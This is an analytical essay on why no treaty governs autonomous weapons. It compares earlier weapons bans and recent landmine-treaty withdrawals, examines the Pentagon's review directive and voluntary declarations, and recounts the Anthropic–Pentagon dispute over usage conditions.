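The final text's narrow definition removed most of the objections because it let armies keep almost every laser they already had. Armies used lasers constantly to measure distances and guide weapons, and the Pentagon called them "absolutely vital". Britain feared that a broader rule would force it to restrict rangefinders and make its other weapons less accurate.

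Blinding was also of little military value to the large armies, since a rifle already puts a soldier out of action. Nobody published a measurement of this, but the United States cancelled its laser weapon within weeks of supporting the ban, which suggests it saw little need for it. The lasers were small enough to spread to many other armies, and American pilots and gunners would have been obvious targets. The US official who explained the cancellation called it a chance to stop proliferation.

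Public revulsion also helped. The ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and won the support of doctors, veterans and organisations of blind people. But revulsion alone was not enough. Although the ICRC had described the injuries in detail by 1991, most governments remained indifferent until the weapons were about to go on sale.

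The Outer Space Treaty fits the same explanation, apart from the revulsion. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons or missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. The United States and the Soviet Union did not need nuclear weapons in orbit because they already had missiles on land and in submarines, which were easier to control. The treaty took effect 15 months after negotiations began.

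A narrow definition can also make a ban easy to evade. In 1899 governments at The Hague promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating gas. This ban, too, came before wide use, and it failed. In April 1915 Germany, which had accepted the promise, released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, and its defenders argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells.

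### Would autonomous weapons qualify?

Governments could write a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, but the definition they agreed in September 2026 is broad. It classifies weapons by what they can do, while the laser protocol bans only lasers designed to blind. A ban on every laser capable of blinding someone would have included many rangefinders. The CCW definition similarly includes the automatic guns that protect ships, so a workable treaty has to prohibit only some of the weapons that meet the definition. The closest equivalent to the laser ban is probably the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

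The bigger difference from blinding lasers is military value. Jamming and the shortage of pilots give armies strong reasons to want drones that need no operator, and no ordinary weapon replaces these drones as easily as a rifle replaces a blinding laser. Armies could keep terminal guidance under a ban, which would limit the loss, but they could no longer send drones to search for targets alone, the ability that saves the most labour.

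Revulsion is weaker for a similar reason. A blinding laser causes a distinctive injury that a photograph can show, but an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one. The moral objection is to how the decision to attack was made, which is harder to show in a picture. Campaigners have still made "killer robots" a familiar phrase, and many governments share their objection, so this condition is partly met.

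The timing is also worse for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 1995 blinding lasers were close enough to production to worry governments, but no army yet depended on them. Armies are already testing autonomous drones in a war they fear losing.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

Countries may leave a treaty agreed in peacetime when they face a serious threat. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that on 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Finland followed, and *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the five departures as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

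| Country | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The treaty requires a state that leaves to explain why. All five public explanations mention worsening security, and four name Russia. Lithuania made the most detailed military case in its notice, United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It wanted mines to slow an invasion and exhaust enemy troops psychologically, and it noted that Ukraine's membership had not stopped Russia from mining Ukrainian land. Latvia said in United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that no alternative could replace mines used alongside other weapons.

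In its notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025), Poland objects that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". This asymmetry is the main weakness of a treaty that the large powers have not joined. Members accept it while war seems unlikely, but reconsider when the risk of war seems to rise.

Finland's explanation, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), is the shortest and simply says that the country wants to reintroduce the mines. According to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025), Finland and Lithuania planned to start producing them in 2026.

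Critics doubt that mines will make these countries safer. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that civilians made up 90 per cent of recorded casualties of mines and similar explosives in 2024, and that almost half of those civilians were children. Lithuania replies that it will fence and mark its minefields, record where the mines are and clear them once the fighting stops. Those precautions should reduce the harm, but they are hard to maintain during an invasion, especially if the enemy captures the minefield.

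Landmine deaths and injuries were already rising for other reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The five countries were still bound by the treaty for nearly all of that year.

The five countries that left made up about 3 per cent of the treaty's 166 members, and Lebanon has since joined. Nearly all the pressure to leave fell on the few members that border Russia. Eight members had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five have left, Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations, and only Norway and Belarus, Russia's ally, remain as before. Norway belongs to NATO, as the five do, so a border with Russia does not by itself force a government to leave.

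### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war when the six months end, it must wait until the war is over. Ukraine instead suspended the treaty on 17 July 2025, as it told the UN (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025). In parliament, 299 of the 334 members present supported the decision, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*.

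Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given Russia an advantage that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention. It added that the treaty now restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reported. Because the treaty does not mention suspension, Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention, which sets out the general law of treaties, to justify suspending it. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) finds that reasoning flawed.

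The strongest legal argument against Ukraine's claim is that the treaty's drafters had refused a very similar exception. At Oslo in 1997, most governments rejected a proposal to let a member use mines temporarily in a war against a state outside the treaty, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *ICBL Statement on Universalization* (2025). In December 2025 the treaty's members concluded that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and that Ukraine remains bound.

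Their decision settles the legal question for the other members, but they can't make Ukraine comply. As of December 2026, Ukraine still considered the treaty suspended for the rest of the war. The ban on leaving during a war was meant for this situation, but it has led to a legal dispute without changing Ukraine's position.

### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. AFP reported, in a summary published by Bangladesh's state news agency, BSS, that no country had previously left that treaty or any of the four other humanitarian disarmament treaties. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions. It began to consider leaving after the United States started supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania abandons cluster munition ban*.

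In its notice of withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024), Lithuania's government said it had joined early in the hope that its neighbours would follow, but they had not. It also argued that newer cluster munitions self-destruct more reliably and leave fewer unexploded bombs. Norway's foreign minister called the decision regrettable and said that states had to keep such commitments even though European security had changed.

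Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps people injured by these weapons, disputes their military value. It cites a British finding that more accurate attacks on individual vehicles would have worked better in Kosovo, and reports that American forces in Iraq in 2003 had to halt advances because of their own unexploded bombs. These are good reasons to doubt the older models, but they don't show how well newer ones would work against a large invading army.

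A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner. Ukraine and its neighbours have more use for drones that resist jamming than for cluster munitions, and Russia has said it wants no new restrictions. If Russia stayed outside a treaty, its neighbours could use the argument Poland made about mines. A stricter exit clause would not necessarily keep them in the treaty and might discourage them from joining.

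## Was diplomacy too slow, or were the main military powers unwilling?

About twelve years passed between governments putting autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda and the routine use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Most past weapons treaties took less than a third of that time to negotiate and bring into force, so lack of time doesn't explain why there is no treaty. The main reason is probably that several military powers did not want one, although most other governments were also slow to ask for one.

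### Why law might lag behind technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in 1980 as a dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his conclusion that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

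His example was the car. Engineers could easily have changed its design in 1908, but nobody could predict how it would affect the air. Decades later the effect was well known, but too many other things depended on the car for its design to be changed easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this difficulty to groups that form around a technology and want to keep it. In Ukraine these would include the companies that sell guidance software and the commanders who would need several times as many drones to hit each truck without it.

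Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. For a weapon, the nearest equivalent is a moratorium, which governments can lift if their fears prove wrong. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) notes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, called for national moratoria in April 2013. But in a later working paper, the Russian Federation (2021) opposed both a moratorium and a binding treaty, and called talks on rules of conduct premature. Uncertainty about future harm is a reason to choose the reversible measure, so it doesn't explain why Russia rejected both.

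A moratorium does have a drawback. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping decisions reversible is expensive, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some ability to predict the harm. For an army, the drawback would be falling behind a rival that ignored the moratorium.

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that law falls behind technology partly because many laws assume the world will not change. In 1958, for example, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon suspected that about half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the rule until 1996. Marchant also thought that legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower while technology sped up. He doubted that anyone could slow the technology down,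 particularly if it had military value, so he wanted more adaptable law.

The CCW meets ten days a year and is slow in the way Marchant described. But its members choose the number of days, and in November 2026 they adopted neither of two proposals for more.

### Scholars who doubt that law must lag

In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) points out that most inventions require no change in the law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Similarly, a better battery that lets a drone fly further raises no new question under the laws of war.

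In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) describes four kinds of legal problem that a new technology can create. It may need a special law, it may leave people unsure how an old law applies, an old law may cover too much or too little, or the reason for the old law may have disappeared. Autonomous weapons raise at least the first two. The first is whether a special law should forbid software from choosing people as targets. The second is how far ahead of a strike a commander can make a judgment that still counts under existing law, which governments could answer in shared guidance without a treaty.

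Law adapts to new technology more easily within a country than between countries. A national court has to decide the case in front of it even if the law is unclear, so the law adapts by default. No court has that role for weapons, and Crootof argues that international law, left alone, develops in reaction to what states have already done. The first armies to use autonomous weapons would then largely shape the rules for using them. She still insists that "law is not doomed to follow technology" if governments write rules early, but she warned in 2015 that time was running out.

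### A test with dates

A treaty comes before a weapon only if

negotiation time + time to entry into force < lead time.

It restrains the weapon's use only if the states that would field it also accept the treaty.

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons and Human Rights Watch's first call for a ban both date from late 2012, and the CCW took up the subject in November 2013. AI-guided drones came into routine use in 2025 and 2026, so governments had about 12 or 13 years to act. The landmine treaty took 29 months from the start of negotiations to entry into force. Even 12 years is 144 months, about five times as long (144 ÷ 29 = 5.0).

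Both dates are open to argument. The table takes November 2025 as the date of routine use.

| Danger recognised | Weapon in use | Lead time in months | Divided by 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, Nov 2012 | AI-guided drones, Nov 2025 | 156 | 5.4 |
| CCW agenda, Nov 2013 | AI-guided drones, Nov 2025 | 144 | 5.0 |
| CCW agenda, Nov 2013 | autonomous weapons, not fielded by Nov 2026 | over 156 | over 5.4 |
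| Expert group meets, Nov 2017 | AI-guided drones, Nov 2025 | 96 | 3.3 |
| CCW agenda, Nov 2013 | disputed Libyan case, Mar 2020 | 76 | 2.6 |
| Expert group meets, Nov 2017 | disputed Libyan case, Mar 2020 | 28 | 0.97 |
| CCW agenda, Nov 2013 | Harpy, early 1990s | none | none |

The third row is the most accurate for autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because most drones in Ukraine have only terminal guidance. The Libyan rows favor the view that diplomacy was too slow, because they count one disputed report as fielding. Even so, if governments had waited until 2017 to start, a treaty as quick as the landmine ban would have missed the Libyan date by only a month.

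The answer depends more on which treaty is used for comparison than on which dates are chosen. The protocol on blinding lasers took 42 months and would also have fitted comfortably into most of the periods in the table. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections, took 205 months and would not have fitted into any period with a known end. If an autonomous weapons treaty needed inspectors who could examine drone software, diplomacy might have been too slow to produce it, but states have not yet begun negotiating inspections.

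The refusal of December 2021 is more telling than the total. When the CCW's review conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate that month, 47 months remained until November 2025, enough time to negotiate another protocol like the one on blinding lasers. Nobody in the room knew how much time was left, and Russia's full invasion of Ukraine was still two months away. But Russia had said three months earlier that it was too soon, and the opponents did not argue that there was too little time.

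The second condition, acceptance by the states that would field the weapon, fails whichever dates one picks.

### Autonomous weapons older than the talks

If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, such weapons existed before the talks began, and governments were already too late to prevent them. Crootof makes this objection in detail. She defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets independently, so a ship's gun with that capability counts even if its crew always supervises it.

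By that definition, armed forces already had many autonomous weapons when the talks began. The Aegis system on American warships has a mode that fires defensively on its own, meant for when the crew is incapacitated. Twenty-three American allies used versions of Aegis or of the automatic guns that defend ships at close range. Israel had sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The Russian and Chinese navies had a sea mine that waits for a passing ship and releases a torpedo at it.

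Crootof concludes that autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful as a class, since armies use them lawfully and hardly anyone complains. She also expects states to refuse a ban on weapons that are effective and have no substitute. Both conclusions are sound for the ship guns, which have to react faster than a person can. But a treaty can exempt those guns, as the protocol on blinding lasers exempted rangefinders. Governments would then have had time to address the weapons that worry them, those that move around and choose among vehicles or people, before they were in use.

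The older weapons also weaken the excuse that nobody could foresee the harm. Croy argues that prediction is a matter of degree. Planners in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars, because they had decades of experience with similar machines. Governments in 2013 likewise had experience with automated defences, including bad experience. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft, and the ship's Aegis system may have played a part.

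Caution as well as technical limits held armies back. Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous strikes had been technically possible for some time. Crootof cites people with practical experience who thought armies did not want fully autonomous weapons, because a weapon without human supervision is more likely to hit the wrong target or waste expensive ammunition. Part of the lead time therefore came from military caution, which jamming and a shortage of pilots later weakened in Ukraine.

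### Four explanations for the missing treaty

Observers usually blame the consensus rule, disagreement over definitions, military interest, or the belief that existing law is enough. Each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rule | supporters make a treaty once they leave the CCW | supporters could leave but stay |
| Definitions | opposition softens once states agree on a definition | the same states still object afterwards |
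| Military interest | objectors want the weapons and resist more as they prove useful | states that want the weapons accept limits on them |
| Existing law is enough | objectors accept texts that restate the law | objectors remove existing duties from the text |

The consensus rule let a few governments block a treaty, but it did not make them want to. Their votes in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, show their positions. Russia voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says that Russia also voted against ten separate paragraphs and found the purpose of the text "unacceptable". India voted against the first resolution in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in October 2026. The United States voted for the first resolution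 and against the latest.

The consensus rule also doesn't explain why nobody has negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. The Russian Federation told the UN in 2024 that moving the subject to another forum seemed counterproductive, but it could not have prevented a move. Supporters of a treaty have stayed because they want the large powers to join it, and this has weakened their bargaining position. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours of the November conference because, according to a Brazilian diplomat, they feared leaving with nothing.

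Disagreement over definitions was a real difficulty in the early years. Crootof complained in 2015 that diplomats, engineers and philosophers were talking past one another. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, still lists ambiguous definitions first among the obstacles to regulation, ahead of dual use, strategic rivalry and verification. Russia also said in its 2024 submission that the lack of an agreed definition complicated the talks.

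The expert group then agreed on a definition in September 2026. Eleven weeks later, at the review conference, Russia and the United States still opposed negotiating a treaty. Definitions took much of the group's time, but settling them did not change either country's position. Negotiators might also have needed less precision than they thought. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that new law would mainly create a duty to keep meaningful human control over force, rather than ban a category of weapons. Such a duty depends less on exactly which weapons the category includes.

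**The belief that existing law is enough** has respectable arguments behind it. According to a 2024 United Nations record of the talks, some delegations said the laws of war apply and are sufficient. The law article *Autonomous Weapons* also reports arguments that autonomous weapons may be more discriminating than existing ones, and that rules for a fast-changing technology would be hard to write and likely to backfire. The laws of war can deal with some cases. A Harpy detects only radars, so an army can use it lawfully in many places where a drone that hunts for trucks would be reckless.

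In another paper, the Russian Federation (2024) took the strongest version of this view, that the law "does not need to be adapted" to these weapons. If that were its only objection, Russia should have had little difficulty with writing the existing law down. But Russia and the United States were among the states that had predictability and reliability removed from the September 2026 text, though commanders can hardly obey the existing law with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict. Those states could reply that others would read new duties into the words. Turkey, however, accepted the text after stating that it only repeated existing obligations, as a government that sincerely held this view would.

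The evidence is clearest for **military interest**. Russia wrote in 2025 that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests". Israel told the UN that autonomous weapons may serve "both military necessity and humanitarian considerations". According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel all resisted binding rules in November. Crootof's 2015 list of countries that make or use weapons with autonomous functions includes all six.

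That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because her list also includes Norway, Spain and the Netherlands, which the diplomats did not name. Owning a ship gun evidently doesn't make a government oppose a treaty. Plans for new weapons are better evidence. The Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, just as the United States was voting against negotiations. The change of president in 2025 could explain the American vote, though the United States had already opposed a binding treaty under the previous two presidents.

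History fits this explanation too. Crootof notes that governments were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but much less willing once they had aeroplanes. She mentions chemical weapons as an exception, since they can be useful in battle, yet the ban on them is among the most effective. Military value therefore makes a ban harder but not impossible. Reaching Critical Will observed in 2024 that the states blocking progress were mostly the ones that had rejected earlier weapons bans, which suggests that some of them dislike such treaties whatever the weapon.

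Military interest best explains why the objectors object, and because the Geneva talks require consensus, a few objections were enough to block agreement. Arguments about definitions and existing law probably persuaded some governments, but they also gave the objectors reasons to offer in public.

### A treaty outside the CCW by 2018

If Austria had copied Canada's approach to the landmine treaty in July 2015 by inviting willing governments to negotiate, and the process had taken as long as it did for landmines, a treaty on autonomous weapons would have entered into force in December 2017.

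An early treaty banning autonomous weapons would have had too few members. By May 2014, after the first informal meeting, only five states had called for a ban, while the landmine treaty needed forty ratifications to take effect. Support grew later, and a treaty that regulated the weapons without banning them might have attracted more governments. But most countries had not yet decided what they wanted, so Russia and the United States were not solely responsible for the early delay.

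By 2024 many more states had taken a position. States and groups of states sent 58 submissions for the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and campaigners counted 47 that supported some prohibition or regulation. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States among those opposed to a treaty or undecided. Very probably, none of these seven would have joined a treaty by 2018.

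Russia would therefore have been free to send the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, even if everyone agreed that it was an autonomous weapon. Ukraine is harder to predict, but it had joined the landmine treaty and might have joined this one. If it had, its army could have kept terminal guidance, so the great majority of its AI-guided drones would probably not have changed. But the treaty would have forbidden the reported test with ten drones in 2024 and the later ones in Crimea.

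It is doubtful that Ukraine would have obeyed a treaty. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages. If those rules applied during the Crimean tests, the army either broke them or found an exception. A treaty would have been harder to set aside than a ministry's rules, but Ukraine suspended the landmine treaty when it thought the war required it.

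The treaty would have changed almost nothing in Gaza, because Israel would not have been a member and Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. A duty like the one Sauer describes, to keep meaningful control over all use of force, might have applied to a 20-second approval, but only for states that had accepted it.

The largest effect might have been on countries that were not fighting. If the treaty had copied the landmine treaty's ban on production and transfer, European members could not have built autonomous drones for themselves or supplied them to Ukraine. Some would probably have reconsidered their membership after 2022, as Finland and its neighbours did with the landmine treaty.

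### Would stigma have reached the states outside?

A treaty can influence governments that never join it by making a weapon disreputable. Crootof notes that the landmine treaty gets much of the credit for the stigma on mines. In June 2014 the United States, which had not joined, promised to stop producing or acquiring mines that the treaty bans. A treaty can also change how officers think about a weapon. Military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, not merely because a treaty forbids them.

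A treaty in 2018 would have been well timed, because no army yet depended on drones that choose among vehicles or people. Officials who disliked the idea could have cited a clear rule while giving up little military advantage. Ukraine's promise of human approval suggests that some stigma exists even without a treaty.

Landmines also support the case against. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to the Ukrainian army. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) told the expert group that battlefield pressures seemed stronger than the normative and ethical pressures restraining autonomous weapons. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

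Stigma also depends on someone noticing the violation. The Hoover essay credits the taboo on chemical weapons partly to institutions that monitor it. Crootof, who thinks stigma can work, warns that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon operated autonomously, and the dispute over the Zaporizhzhia drone confirmed her warning. A government could therefore use a weapon's autonomous mode and say that a pilot had chosen the target.

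Stigma against autonomous weapons would probably restrain armies at peace more than those of Russia and Ukraine. Armies at peace can wait, and their parliaments ask what they buy, while Russia and Ukraine each fear losing and can hide what their software does. A treaty in 2018 might have delayed autonomous drones in countries that were not yet using them, but it probably would not have kept them out of the war in Ukraine, where armies first had a strong reason to use them.

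## Rules faster than treaties: national policy and suppliers' conditions

A government can regulate its own army without asking other states, and a company can refuse to sell. Governments and companies have both made rules for military AI within about a year, and sometimes weeks. But the rule that has lasted longest does not prohibit any weapon. Anthropic tried to impose a stricter one on the Pentagon, and the attempt failed as soon as the Pentagon objected.

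### What the Pentagon's review requires

Ashton Carter, then US deputy defence secretary, signed *Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* on 21 November 2012, and it took effect that day. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons.

As Lawfare explains, the directive sets out when a weapon needs an extra review on top of the Pentagon's ordinary procedures. It neither bans nor permits any particular weapon. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research in the first and the head of acquisition in the second.

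Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that flies along a road and attacks any military truck it finds. In the first review, officials have to verify that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and keeps the drone within the area and time its commander intends. If the drone can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. They also check a preliminary legal opinion and the plans for testing.

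The second review requires completed steps, not just plans. Testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Soldiers must have adequate training, and the lawyers must have finished their work.

If engineers later modify the drone to attack boats, it probably needs both reviews again, because the earlier approval doesn't cover substantial changes to its targets or algorithms. An army that updated its software as often as Ukraine's does would constantly have to decide which changes were substantial.

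Many weapons need no senior review. Drones with only terminal guidance are exempt, as are supervised guns that defend a base against incoming missiles. The base-defence exemption covers only guns that target equipment, so under the directive a gun that fired automatically at people approaching the same base would need approval from three officials. The Red Cross would ban such a gun.

The deputy secretary can also waive the whole procedure in cases of "urgent military need". Congress addressed notification of these waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

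### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "fielding" but not an appropriate level of human judgment. The phrase doesn't specify who must judge, how long before the strike, or over how large an area. A colonel who sends a drone down one road for twenty minutes, after a scout has counted the trucks, has clearly exercised judgment, but so, arguably, has one who sends fifty drones over a whole district for two days. Reviewers could approve the first plan and reject the second, but the text doesn't specify the limit.

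Lawyers often learn what a vague word means by reading past decisions, but nobody outside the Pentagon can do that with its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

Even the Pentagon's description of the directive is confusing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive has a review procedure for weapons that attack without a person approving each target. The official may have counted the decision to launch as approval.

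A draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would fill some of the gap. Arms Control Today reports that the bill would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The military would also have to record how the weapon selected its targets and log failures and near misses. Such records would help settle disputes like the one over the Zaporizhzhia drone. The bill would also write the review procedure into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop it alone. The House committee's version has fewer requirements and mainly tells the Pentagon to update its own policy.

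### The 2026 rewrite

The directive has lasted well, although one official can replace it. The first Trump administration changed it in 2017 only to correct references and office names. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, took on a fuller revision in 2022, and the department issued it in January 2023. Breaking Defense found that the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

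The revision was partly meant to correct a misunderstanding. According to War on the Rocks, many people inside the Pentagon believed that the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons. This belief may have restrained the armed forces more than the text did, since officials rarely propose a weapon they think is banned.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 text still seems to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

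The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and wants AI adopted faster. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, so it doesn't necessarily mean a weaker review. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to make the ally close its bases to American forces.

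Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months. If he is right, a yearly review is not too frequent. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should protect the human role by law. His suggestion seems sensible, since a yearly review lets officials keep up with the technology but also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules.

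The more immediate weakness is a lack of staff. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which lists 64 efforts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, adds that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February and that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed*, covering the same audit, reports that officials admitted their AI projects, including weapons, don't always follow the guidelines closely.

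The Pentagon is moving quickly to buy and use drones. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations, more than a year before the Geneva expert group's mandate ends. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Despite its name, the command covers unmanned systems in general, so its creation doesn't prove that the Pentagon plans to field many weapons that choose their own targets.

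### Voluntary declarations

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. Israel attended but did not endorse it.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no |
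| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | no | no |

The texts became more detailed as the large powers dropped out. At A Coruña, in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained free.

The United States presented its own declaration at the 2023 summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched a revised version with other governments nine months later, and 58 states, not including Russia or China, had endorsed it by late 2024. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that does not work as intended. The first draft also included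 a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

It is hard to show that the declaration changed how any army behaves. The United States could comply with few changes because Directive 3000.09 already required most of it. Other governments may have had more to change, but the declaration doesn't oblige them to report what they have done. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. Austria helped lead these groups while also campaigning for a treaty, so it evidently considered the two compatible.

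### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also set conditions on how their products are used. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It accepted most military uses but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic a few days to agree.

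Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes his reason: "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make the technology more reliable. He objected to the surveillance because the government may legally buy records such as people's movements and browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

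The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. That concern is reasonable because voters can't remove a supplier as they can a president, and a commander needs to know that software will keep working during an operation. But it doesn't explain why the government did more than find another supplier.

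On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The cases are about whether the government may punish Anthropic for its conditions, so even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on those terms.

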